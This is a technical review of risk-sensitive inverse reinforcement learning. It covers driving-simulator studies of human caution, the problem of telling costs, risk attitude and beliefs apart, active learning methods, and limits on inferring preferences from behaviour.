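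The risk-sensitive model was better for eight of the ten participants, with the largest improvements for participants 10 (32%) and 1 (26%). For participants 5, 6 and 7 the improvement was 5% or less. Averaged over all ten, its error was 5.85, compared with 5.96 for the risk-neutral model. The averages are this close because the risk-sensitive model did much worse for participant 9. Without that participant they are 5.2 and 6.0.

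Participant 9's inferred envelope covered almost every possible distribution, so the learner predicted the behaviour of someone who plans for the worst case. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this participant needed more training data. That is plausible, because the pruning algorithm starts from the worst case, which also means that the method makes its largest errors when it has learned least. The risk-neutral model predicted participant 9 about as well as it predicted the average participant, so assuming risk neutrality would have worked better here. The predictions for participant 8, whom Majumdar and colleagues describe as risk-neutral, show a milder form of the same problem.

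The paper describes the risk-neutral predictions as solutions to the same planning problem, with an expected value in place of the risk measure. This implies that both models used the same cost weights, inferred from the participant's reactions, so the risk-neutral model could not explain the retreat by assigning a higher cost to closeness. The game therefore tested whether adding a risk envelope improves predictions when the cost weights are fixed. That is an easier test to pass than a comparison with a risk-neutral model that fits its own cost weights.

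### The simulator study

In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the risk-neutral learner fitted its own cost weights to each participant's driving, using the same features and noisy-choice model as the risk-sensitive learner. Both models looked two leader manoeuvres ahead, the horizon that worked better for the risk-neutral one.

The leader now chose a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, regardless of what the follower did. It did nothing, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, and swapped lanes with probability 0.1. Participants had to follow it closely, stay behind it and avoid a collision. As before, they knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for about a minute to provide training data and about another minute for the test. Every participant faced the same sequences of manoeuvres.

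The test drive consisted of 51 segments of 1.5 seconds each. The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the average prediction error in each participant's test drive.

| Participant | Following distance | Relative speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
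| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

For following distance, the risk-sensitive model was better for every participant, by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. There was no exception like participant 9 in the joystick game, probably in part because the model was fitted by maximum likelihood instead of pruning.

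Singh and colleagues expected smaller gains for sideways position, because the danger came mostly from the leader's braking and accelerating, but the percentage gains were not smaller. The average sideways gain was 11.0%, and participant 4, the clearest case of a risk-neutral driver, had a gain of 12.0% there, compared with 2.6% for following distance. The sideways errors were already small, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, so an improvement of a few centimetres can be a large percentage. But if the improvement came only from a better account of collision risk, it should be concentrated in the direction of travel. Some of it may come from having more parameters to fit.

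### Three drivers

Participant 2 stayed about six car-lengths, or 25 metres, behind the leader. The inferred envelope gave the leader's braking a weight between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although its true probability was 0.3, and gave acceleration a low weight within a narrow range. A CVaR envelope always contains the true distribution, and this one doesn't, so no value of $\alpha$ describes this driver. Fitting $\alpha$ alone would have missed this pattern, which is an argument for inferring the whole envelope.

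The risk-neutral model clearly beat the risk-sensitive one in four of participant 2's segments. The risk-sensitive model underestimated how much the driver would speed up in one segment, predicted braking about one manoeuvre too early in two, and predicted too little deceleration in the last. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting of the envelope and recommend more training data. They add that the cars were five or six car-lengths apart each time, so the errors mattered little. When the gap fell below four car-lengths, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to braking, and the driver did brake. The risk-neutral model spread its probability widely and favoured trajectories that closed the gap further. For a robot that has to avoid accidents, accuracy at close range matters more than accuracy at 25 metres, but this is one episode with one driver.

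Participant 5's envelope was almost the opposite. It gave the leader's braking a very low weight and barely constrained the weight on acceleration. Singh and colleagues call this driver averse to risk and ambiguity, and attribute several early braking manoeuvres to uncertainty about the leader's acceleration. This explanation is hard to follow, because a driver who fears that the leader will pull away has a reason to speed up. The risk-sensitive model's predictions were nonetheless 13.3% better than the risk-neutral ones, so the model captured some regularity in the driving, but it is much less clear that this regularity was a risk attitude.

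Participant 4 followed at about three car-lengths. The envelope was small and had no noticeable bias, and the two models predicted this driver about equally well. This is a useful check that the risk-sensitive method does not find caution in every driver.

### What the fitted weights reveal

Singh and colleagues published the cost weights that both learners inferred for participants 2 and 5. The closeness feature is zero until the relative position falls below 2.5 metres, where the two cars almost touch. The distance feature grows slowly as the follower falls further behind that point.

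| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Distance | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Relative speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerkiness | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

The weights in each fit sum to one, including two for sideways movement that the table leaves out. Singh and colleagues describe participant 2's two sets of weights as extremely similar. Since the risk-sensitive predictions were still 22% better, they conclude that adjusting costs can't replace a risk measure. Participant 5's two sets of weights differ a great deal, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the better predictions needed both the different costs and the risk measure.

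For participant 5, the risk-neutral learner put a weight of 0.188 on closeness, 2.5 times the risk-sensitive learner's 0.075, but this gap does not seem to come from misreading caution as cost. In the following-distance example, the risk-neutral learner inferred $k = 8$ when the truth was 2 because the driver gave braking more weight than its probability. Participant 5's envelope gives braking less weight than its true probability of 0.3, so a risk-neutral learner, which uses 0.3, should have needed a lower closeness weight to produce the same behaviour.

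Participant 2's result also contradicts the simple account, but in the opposite direction. This driver's envelope allowed braking a probability of up to 0.85 instead of 0.3, so a risk-neutral learner should have inflated the closeness weight by a factor of up to 2.8. Instead, its fitted weight is about half the risk-sensitive one. For both drivers, then, the difference is the opposite of what the one-step example predicts. The prediction also fails for the ratio of the closeness weight to the distance weight, which reflects the trade-off that sets the gap. When the learner ignores risk, this ratio rises almost sevenfold for participant 5 and falls by half for participant 2.

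One reason may be that the data provide little information about the closeness weight. When a driver stays 25 metres back, the closeness feature is never active, so its weight affects the fit only through candidate trajectories that would have ended in a near-collision within the next three seconds. The likelihood also has local maxima, so a different starting point might give different weights. Singh and colleagues report no margins of error for the weights.

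The fitted costs are implausible as a literal description of a driver's preferences. With the published weights and feature formulas, participant 2's risk-sensitive fit gives a cost of 0.37 per time step for following 25 metres behind the leader and 0.17 for occupying the same position on the road as the leader, so a long gap is about twice as bad as a crash. The model can still predict well because every prediction starts from the participant's actual position and runs for only 1.5 seconds, during which the gap can't change much. Predicting how she will adjust her speed in that time doesn't require explaining why she chose to be 25 metres back. If a car drove for several minutes using these costs, it would probably drift closer to the leader.

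The weights therefore don't measure how much caution a risk-neutral learner wrongly attributes to cost. They do show that two learners with the same features can infer quite different preferences from the same minute of one person's driving, so an engineer who wanted the costs for another purpose would have to choose between them. The better predictions favour the risk-sensitive learner, but the improvement is too small to confirm each of its weights.

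### How far to trust the comparison

Neither study reports a significance test. A rough one is easy to do from the published tables. If the two models were equally good and each participant were a coin toss, eight or more of ten participants would favour the same model about 11% of the time. All ten would do so 0.2% of the time. The joystick result on its own could easily be luck, but the simulator result for following distance is unlikely to be, even allowing for the fact that all ten drivers faced one and the same test sequence. (If that sequence happened to suit the risk-sensitive model, it suited it ten times.)

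A consistent advantage doesn't establish what caused it. Singh and colleagues note that their model includes the risk-neutral one as a special case. The envelope adds eight adjustable numbers, so with a perfect search the model can't fit the training data worse. Testing on a separate minute of driving protects against the crudest overfitting, but that minute had the same driver, leader and probabilities. A model could therefore do well by fitting the effective weight each driver put on each manoeuvre in this game. In the following-distance example, the wrong model also predicted perfectly until the probability of braking changed, and neither study changed its probabilities.

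The simulator study averages the error over all the trajectories a model predicts, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A model that spreads probability over many trajectories therefore has a higher error, even if its most likely trajectory is exactly right. Part of the risk-sensitive model's advantage may come from more confident predictions, which are useful when the confidence is justified but aren't evidence about risk attitudes.

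The bigger problem is that nobody told the participants the probabilities. The risk-neutral model assumes that a driver averages over the true probabilities, so it can fail because the driver is risk-averse or because the driver has the odds wrong. Participants in the joystick game almost inevitably had them wrong. A minute of erratic driving had a 47% chance of containing no slowing at all, so many participants began the test with little or no experience of slowing, the event that mattered most.

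The lead car in the simulator braked often enough for people to learn its braking rate. Someone who counted 40 manoeuvres perfectly would usually estimate the probability of braking at 0.15 to 0.45, so an honest estimation error is unlikely to explain participant 2's range of 0.5 to 0.85. Fear of braking could explain it, as could a firm but mistaken belief that the lead car brakes most of the time.

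Neither study tested a model of a risk-neutral driver with mistaken beliefs. This model would replace the envelope with a single fitted distribution, which would need only three free numbers for four manoeuvres. It is the obvious alternative, and in Carbone, Dong and Hey's experiment with money, a single distribution did almost as well as a set of them. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 10.6% comes from planning for the worst distribution in a set and how much from replacing the true probabilities with the driver's own.

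Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their setting mixes ambiguity and risk, because people may form estimates of the probabilities as they drive. Those estimates can change between the training minute and the test. A simulated crash also has no consequence for a participant beyond a bad result, and Holt and Laury's hypothetical payments were a poor guide to caution at high real stakes. People's behavior when following an erratic car could differ in degree or in kind when their own safety depends on it.

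### Later tests with people and robots

No larger replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later test is *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which applied the pruning method to people driving behind another car in the CARLA simulator. It focused mainly on choosing the lead car's manoeuvres so that each one gives the learner new information.

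In each four-second period, the leader kept its speed, accelerated or braked. The published probabilities of these actions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1, so at least one is a misprint. Participants drove through 40 periods to get used to the leader, then through another 40. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or compare how well the inferred envelope and a risk-neutral model predict human driving. It presents only one envelope in detail, from a driver described as risk-seeking.

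Most of that envelope's boundary comes from a single period, the 25th. The driver kept a high speed for about four seconds while the gap between the cars was closing fast, and Chen and colleagues infer that the driver thought the leader was unlikely to brake. That is a reasonable reading, but it attributes the behavior to optimism about the leader because a coherent risk measure can't represent a taste for risk. A few seconds of inattention would look the same, and pruning can't undo the effect of a lapse on the envelope.

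Chen and colleagues studied one continuous drive because repeated experiments were very hard. Participants were unfamiliar with the simulator and tended to change their driving style between runs to "do better". Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people adjust their assessments as they watch the leader, while the method assumes a fixed envelope. Both observations apply to the two Stanford studies, where the training and test minutes were consecutive.

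To test prospect theory on people, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site what they would do at a yellow light while returning a rental car. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The probability of a red light was 5% or 95%. Some questions stated the 5% outright, some reported that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated, and some gave no information. Participants answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

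More people preferred to stop than to accelerate in every condition, including at 5%, where accelerating had the lower expected cost. A Boltzmann model can't predict this if the dollar amounts are the only costs, because it never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half, however noisy it assumes the person is. Prospect theory can predict it because it overweights rare losses. Kwon and colleagues found that prospect theory predicted the answers more accurately than the Boltzmann model, especially when people chose the worse option.

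The result supports models that distort probabilities, but it doesn't favour prospect theory over a coherent risk measure. A driver who uses CVaR, a coherent measure, at $\alpha = 0.25$ would treat a 5% chance of a $500 ticket as 20%, which raises the expected ticket from $25 to $100. Costs could also explain the result, because a driver may dislike running a red light for reasons other than the ticket. Prospect theory also had six adjustable parameters, while the Boltzmann model had one. Kwon and colleagues pooled the answers, so the study estimates the group's risk attitude, not any individual's.

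Their second experiment is one of the few in which a model of human risk attitudes was used to control a robot. People stacked cups together with a robot arm, which had to predict which cup the person would reach for and keep out of the way. When the arm's predictions assumed risk-averse choices instead of noisily rational ones, people finished the task more efficiently and preferred working with it. The experiment measures whether the model is useful, which prediction errors on recorded drives don't show.

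Carmakers have a commercial reason to estimate individual caution, since a warning that suits a nervous driver irritates a confident one. Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Warning Errors in Driver Support with Personalized Risk Maps*, describe a system from Honda's research laboratories that estimates a "risk factor" for each driver. A planner computes the acceleration that a very defensive driver would choose, with a risk factor of 1, and the one that a very confident driver would choose, with a risk factor of 0.04. The system then locates the actual driver between them. If the defensive plan is to brake at 2 m/s², the confident plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s², and the driver brakes at 1 m/s², she is two thirds of the way to the defensive end and gets a factor of 0.68. (The actual system uses a curved interpolation instead of this straight line.)

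The risk factor stands for how uncertain the driver is about where the cars will go, and a higher factor makes the system assume wider errors in its predictions. The planner uses the same costs for every driver, so it attributes all differences between drivers to perceived risk, whereas risk-neutral IRL attributes them to costs. A driver who is late for work and a driver who trusts her own predictions would get the same factor if they drove the same way.

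Puphal and colleagues tested the system on simulated drivers. The estimates fluctuated but on average matched the factors the researchers had set, and personalised warnings prevented some missed alarms and some needless ones in leading-car and intersection scenarios. However, the simulated drivers used the same planner as the estimator, so the test shows that the system can recover a factor from its own model, but not that a person's driving can be described by one.

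More recent work has moved away from measuring individual people. The experiments in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, which its abstract calls preliminary, used simulated users. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses risk sensitivity mainly to make the reward distributions easier to learn. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses CVaR as a car's own objective. The car predicts a distribution of returns for each action and picks the action with the highest average return over its worst outcomes. It does this because other road users are unpredictable, and an action with a high overall average can still carry a real chance of an accident. This makes the car cautious without estimating how cautious the people around it are.

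## Whether costs and risk attitude can be told apart

A model can correctly predict the gap a driver leaves and still be wrong about both her costs and her attitude to risk, because many combinations of the two produce the same gap. The identification problem is whether a learner can tell which combination is the true one. This matters most when the learner applies what it inferred to a new situation.

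### Two gaps, two unknowns

In the following-distance example, the driver keeps a gap of $u = 10 - 1/(wk)$ metres, where $k$ measures how much she minds closeness and $w$ is the weight she gives to the leader's braking. Rearranged, this is

$$wk = \frac{1}{10-u}.$$

Each gap therefore determines only the product of $w$ and $k$. If she uses CVaR at level $\alpha$ and knows the probability $p$ of braking, then $w$ is $p/\alpha$, or 1 if $p$ exceeds $\alpha$.

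The driver's gap of 8.75 metres at $p = 0.1$ gives $wk = 0.8$. If $\alpha$ is at least 0.1, the weight $w$ is $0.1/\alpha$, so $k/\alpha = 8$. A risk-neutral driver ($\alpha = 1$) with $k = 8$ would leave this gap, and so would a driver with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 4$. If $\alpha$ is below 0.1, the weight is 1 and $k$ must be 0.8.

Suppose the learner also sees her keep 9.5 metres on a road where $p = 0.5$, which gives $wk = 2$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 or more, the weight would be $0.5/\alpha$ and $k/\alpha$ would be 4, which would contradict the first gap. So $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the weight is 1, and $k = 2$. This rules out $k = 0.8$, so $k/\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.25$.

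The method works only if one probability is below $\alpha$ and the other above it. At $p = 0.2$ she would keep a gap of 9.375 metres, which gives $k/\alpha = 8$ again. The gaps at $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$ would both be 9.5 metres, which gives $k = 2$ but shows only that $\alpha$ is at most 0.5. An engineer who doesn't know $\alpha$ could raise $p$ in small steps and plot $1/(10-u)$ against $p$. The plot rises in a straight line with slope $k/\alpha$ until $p = \alpha$, then stays flat at $k$.

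Small errors in distance can change the inference a lot. If she kept 9.6 metres on the second road instead of 9.5, the learner would infer $k = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.31$. If she kept 9.75 metres, every $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 would fit, including risk neutrality. An error of 25 centimetres could therefore make a very cautious driver indistinguishable from a risk-neutral one, and even the smallest typical prediction error in the joystick game was about twice that.

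The calculation also assumes CVaR. A driver who puts half her weight on the average and half on the worst fifth of cases has a spectral risk measure. With $k = 2.67$ she gives braking a weight of 0.3 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.75 at $p = 0.5$, so she keeps the same gaps as the CVaR driver, 8.75 and 9.5 metres. A third demonstration, on a road where the leader is certain to brake, distinguishes the two drivers. Risk attitude doesn't affect the gap there, and the spectral driver keeps 9.625 metres where the CVaR driver keeps 9.5. That gap determines $k$ whatever risk measure a driver uses, and each of the other gaps then determines her weight on braking at that probability. Majumdar and colleagues used the same idea when they inferred costs from the moments after the leader had moved. The method still assumes that the cost of closeness grows with the square of the shortfall.

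### Belief is a third unknown

So far the driver has known how often the leader brakes. Now suppose she is risk-neutral with $k = 2$ but believes that braking is four times as likely as it is, with her believed probability capped at 1. At $p = 0.1$ she believes the probability is 0.4, and at $p = 0.25$ or more she is certain the leader will brake. Her weights equal the CVaR driver's at every probability, so no number of observed gaps can distinguish the two drivers.

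A different kind of choice can distinguish the driver who overestimates braking from the CVaR driver. Suppose the driver watches the road from a bridge and somebody offers her a ticket that pays 10 if the leader brakes, with $p = 0.1$. Braking is now the good outcome. The driver who overestimates braking values the ticket at 4. The CVaR driver judges it by the worst quarter of cases, in which the leader never brakes, so she values it at 0. The table compares five drivers who all keep 8.75 metres when $p = 0.1$.

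| Driver | Gap at $p = 0.5$ | Gap at $p = 1$ | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, $k = 2$ | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Risk-neutral, $k = 8$ | 9.75 | 9.875 | 1 |
| Half average, half CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = 2.67$ | 9.5 | 9.625 | 0.5 |
| Risk-neutral, $k = 2$, overestimates braking fourfold | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Plans for the worst case, $k = 0.8$ | 8.75 | 8.75 | 0 |

A risk envelope covers both kinds of choice because it sets a lower and an upper limit on the weight given to braking. The driver who overestimates braking has an envelope containing only the weight 0.4, while the CVaR driver's runs from 0 to 0.4. To tell these drivers apart, the learner has to see choices in which braking is good as well as ones in which it is bad, and a task that consists only of keeping a distance provides few in which braking is good.

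Even knowing the whole envelope may not be enough to identify the driver's beliefs. Limits of 0 and 0.4 on the weight given to braking fit a driver who believes the probability of braking is 0.1 and uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, but they also fit one who believes it is 0.2 and uses $\alpha = 0.5$. If both learned that the true probability was 0.1, the first would keep the same gap, while the second would lower the weight on braking to 0.2 and shorten her gap to 7.5 metres.

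Telling the driver the odds would also show whether she was cautious because she didn't know them. If her envelope from 0 to 0.4 reflected only ambiguity, it would shrink to the single value 0.1 and her gap would fall to 5 metres. Repeating the original demonstrations would show neither of these things.

### An envelope that excludes the truth

In the 2018 simulator study, one driver's inferred envelope gave the leader's braking a weight between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, when its true probability was 0.3. Risk aversion alone can't produce such a range. Someone with this envelope would pay up to 5 for a ticket that pays 10 if the leader brakes, although the ticket pays only 3 on average. A risk-averse person who knew the probabilities would never pay more than 3. So either this driver believed the probability was something other than 0.3, or the fitted range is wrong.

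If the driver applied CVaR to a mistaken belief $b$, the envelope's limits would be $b/\alpha$ above and $1 - (1-b)/\alpha$ below, as long as neither reaches 0 or 1. Setting them to 0.85 and 0.5 gives $\alpha = 0.74$ and $b = 0.63$, which would mean the driver was only mildly risk-averse but thought braking was about twice as likely as it was. Attributing the whole gap between 0.3 and 0.85 to risk aversion would instead imply a much more cautious driver, with $\alpha = 0.35$. The split between belief and risk aversion depends on assuming CVaR, and other measures would allow other beliefs within the range. The range was estimated from about a minute of driving.

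If a road sign correctly stated how often cars brake, a driver who had overestimated the frequency might follow more closely, while one who dreads braking would keep the same distance. A warning system could therefore help the first driver by giving her this information, but the second would gain nothing from it.

### Asking the right questions

Cheng and colleagues remove the learner's uncertainty about the client's beliefs by having the learner write the questions, so the client knows the probabilities and the learner knows that she does. In the one-step version, each question offers actions that lead to a few possible states with stated probabilities, and the client picks the action with the lowest risk. She has an unknown cost for each state and an unknown spectral risk measure, which the paper calls a distortion risk measure. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate pairs of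 cost function and risk measure, which includes the true pair.

The main theorem is that any two different candidates would answer at least one question differently. The proof requires at least three states with different costs. With only two cost levels, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, so the answers reveal neither the costs nor the attitude. The lowest cost must be 0 and the highest 1, which only fixes the units. The risk measure also can't put unlimited weight on the worst cases, which excludes worst-case planning.

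A small example shows how the right question separates cost from risk attitude. Suppose nothing happening costs 0 and touching the car ahead costs 1. One candidate is risk-neutral and gives hard braking a cost of 0.4, and the other uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ and gives hard braking a cost of 0.8.

If the learner offers certain hard braking against a chance $q$ of touching, both candidates choose the braking when $q$ is above 0.4 and risk the touch when it is below, so no question of this form can distinguish them. But suppose the learner offers a 50% chance of hard braking against a 30% chance of touching. The risk-neutral candidate compares 0.2 with 0.3 and chooses the braking. The CVaR candidate compares 0.8 with 0.6 and risks the touch. Both bad outcomes fit inside her tail, so CVaR doubles both probabilities and the doubling cancels out. The learner can therefore infer the ratio of the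 costs from questions of this kind, and then infer the attitude from a question in which one option has a certain outcome.

The learner scores each candidate by its regret, the extra risk that the client would have taken on by her answer if that candidate were right. It then gives each candidate a probability proportional to

$$e^{-s \times \text{total regret}},$$

where $s$ is a learning rate. If the client risks the touch, the risk-neutral candidate has a regret of $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ and the CVaR candidate has none. Starting from equal probabilities, $s = 4$ gives the CVaR candidate 60% after this answer, and $s = 10$ gives it 73%.

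Cheng and colleagues prove that if the questions are random, the probability of the true candidate tends to 1. This is because any question very close to one that distinguishes the true candidate from a false one also distinguishes them. Random sampling therefore keeps producing such questions, and each false candidate's regret grows without limit.

Learning from random questions is slow, so the learner can also choose its questions. It measures how well a question separates two candidates by multiplying the regret under each candidate of giving the other's answer. In the example this is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. One method picks the question that best separates the two most probable candidates. The other picks the question with the highest average product over pairs drawn from the current probabilities.

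The simulations used 36 candidates, built from three cost functions, four CVaR levels and three ways of mixing CVaR with the average. Over 25 runs, random questions found the true candidate but took up to 5,000 rounds. Both methods of designing questions were much faster, and the one that separates the top two candidates had a slight advantage. A higher learning rate sped up learning further, but if the rate is too high, the learner can settle on the wrong candidate. The number of rounds partly reflects the learning rate, because the top-two method kept alternating between the same two questions, and a perfectly consistent client's repeated answers give the learner no new information.

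These 36 candidates had CVaR levels from $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.8 under the paper's definition, so none was as cautious as the follower.

A second version covers decisions over an infinite horizon, where the discount factor is also unknown. The client applies her risk measure afresh at every step, and the learner designs all the transition probabilities and sees her whole policy. Cheng and colleagues prove that a distinguishing environment also exists in this version. In simulation, learning took longer, and the designed environments again worked better than random ones. This version would be hard to use on a road, where the laws of physics limit which transition probabilities an engineer can choose. Cheng and colleagues leave the case of limited control to future work.

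They also tested a client who wasn't on the list. Her CVaR level was $\alpha = 0.76$. The list had 21 levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so it included candidates more cautious than the follower, and the levels nearest to hers were 0.74 and 0.78. The learner settled on the closest candidate with designed questions but failed to decide with random ones. The learner's assumptions were only mildly wrong, since the client still used the kind of risk measure it expected. The experiment didn't test a client who buys lottery tickets, or one who doubts the stated probabilities. The learner would presumably become confident in whichever candidate came nearest, because the probabilities it assigns to the candidates always add up to 1.

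When the costs are known amounts of money, a single question is enough in theory to identify a client's risk attitude from a list of candidates. Cheng and colleagues prove that for $L$ candidates, there is a question with $L$ options and $2L+1$ possible losses for which each candidate leads to a different answer. For 36 candidates, the question would have 36 options and 73 possible losses, too many for a client to compare sensibly.

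This is the clearest positive result on identifying costs and risk attitude together. Cheng and colleagues describe the identifiability of coherent risk measures as largely unresolved, but credit Singh and colleagues with settling the one-step case with known, strictly convex costs. That overstates the result, because Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem covers the demonstrator's actions but not her risk envelope.

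### Letting the lead car choose

Chen and colleagues have the learner control the car in front, so it can provoke informative reactions without a questionnaire. They build on the pruning algorithm, in which many cuts remove nothing because earlier ones already went as far in the same direction. A cut's direction depends only on the costs of the demonstrator's action under each event, so the learner can compute it without solving the linear program.

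Before each event, the learner simulates the demonstrator's next action many times for every manoeuvre the lead car could make, drawing the actions at random because it doesn't know her envelope. It then compares the resulting directions with those of earlier useful cuts and gives each manoeuvre a higher score the less similar they are. The probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. In one simulated run, the three possible events had probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17 at the seventh step. The most likely one happened, and the next demonstration removed a region that an ordinary run had still not explored after 47 steps.

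They tested the method on six randomly generated systems with simulated experts. Each system had ten state variables, five controls and three possible events, and the learner knew the costs. For each system they ran the ordinary and the active algorithm 30 times, with 100 demonstrations per run, and measured the error in predicted actions on 200 other demonstrations. They report that the active algorithm converged faster and varied less between runs, but they show the gains only in plots, without numbers.

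The score only roughly predicts how useful a demonstration will be. In the earlier example with mild and hard braking, a wet road gave the second cut that determined the follower's weights, while another gap on the dry road would have added nothing. Yet the two cuts are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a learner choosing between the two roads after the first cut would pick the wet one only about 50.5% of the time under this rule.

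The human test is weaker still. The lead car drew its manoeuvres from fixed probabilities, and Chen and colleagues worked out afterwards which manoeuvres their method would have favoured. In the period that shaped most of one driver's envelope, the method would have given the leader a probability of 0.38 of keeping its speed, 0.42 of accelerating and 0.20 of braking, compared with published fixed probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The leader would have been about half as likely to brake but hardly more likely to accelerate, which is the manoeuvre Chen and colleagues say the method prefers.

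Active learning reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it doesn't help to separate costs from risk attitude. In the driving task the learner still had to infer the costs first, and any error in them carried over into the envelope. Active learning may also make the belief problem worse. A leader that picks informative manoeuvres keeps changing how often it brakes, so a driver who learns from experience keeps changing her beliefs, and the inferred envelope mixes her attitude with beliefs from different periods.

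### How many environments are enough

Lazzati and Metelli divide the problem of learning from a risk-sensitive demonstrator into three: inferring her utility function when the reward is known, inferring the reward when the utility function is known, and inferring both. They solve only the first. One environment usually leaves many utility functions possible, as their examples showed, but they prove that the learner can identify the utility function uniquely if it knows all the best deterministic policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. The result requires at least three states, two actions and two steps.

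This is an enormous amount of data, but a simple example shows why it works. Suppose totals run from 0 to 2, with $U(0) = 0$ and $U(2) = 2$. If she is indifferent between a certain 1 and a 60% chance of 2, then $U(1) = 1.2$. A choice at any other percentage gives only an upper or lower limit on $U(1)$, and each further choice can halve the remaining range. Ten choices would narrow $U(1)$ to a range about 0.002 wide, and the learner would then have to start again for $U(0.5)$.

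Inferring the reward as well is harder. In a single decision, someone with a reward of 4 and a square-root utility behaves exactly like a risk-neutral person with a reward of 2. More generally, a change in the utility can cancel any increasing transformation of the rewards. In a sequence of decisions, rewards add up before the utility applies, so two rewards of 4 give the first person a utility of $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$, while two rewards of 2 give the risk-neutral person a utility of 4. A choice between two such rewards and a chance of a larger one could therefore tell them apart.

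In all these results, varying the probabilities, the stakes or the number of steps removes ambiguity when the learner already knows the form of the demonstrator's risk attitude. Nobody has shown that the learner can identify the right form from the same data.

### What no amount of data removes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem has no solution without such assumptions, even if the learner observes the agent in every environment. They describe the agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and attitude to risk. The learner has to infer both the reward function and the planner from a complete record of the agent's behaviour.

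Any reward function could be the demonstrator's true one, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour that the learner saw. By a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, whatever a robot then does for the demonstrator, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

An obvious reply is that the learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. For the follower, the following explanations all fit every gap she will ever keep:

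- She wants nothing, and her planner simply lists her gaps.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each gap she in fact chooses and 0 for any other, and she takes the highest immediate reward.
- She loves closeness and hates short journeys, and always picks the gap that is worst by her own standard.

Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first two add only a few lines to such a description, so they are close to the simplest possible. The third reverses the signs of the reasonable explanation and is about as long. A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude any of them. (These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. In an artificial language with a one-character name for the right answer, the right answer would be the shortest.)

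Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would call reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They state this as a conjecture and support it with examples.

Risk-sensitive IRL avoids the degenerate explanations through its assumptions. Coherent risk measures are monotone, so someone who minimises one can't prefer an option that costs more in every outcome. This rules out the driver who always picks what she likes least. Requiring the cost weights to sum to one rules out the driver who wants nothing, and using a short list of features rules out a separate reward for each gap. Few people would object to these assumptions, but none of them came from the demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They infer that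 people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

It is harder to tell whether caution itself is a preference or a mistake. Suppose an engineer has told the follower the probabilities, watched her when braking was certain and found that $k = 2$. She still gives a one-in-ten chance a weight of 0.4. The gaps she keeps do not show whether she wants to treat danger this way or is making an error she would like to avoid. If she wants this, a car that drives for her should keep 8.75 metres. If it is an error, the car should keep 5 metres, which would lower her average cost from 8.9 to 7.5.

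The engineer could ask her, but her answer may change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.
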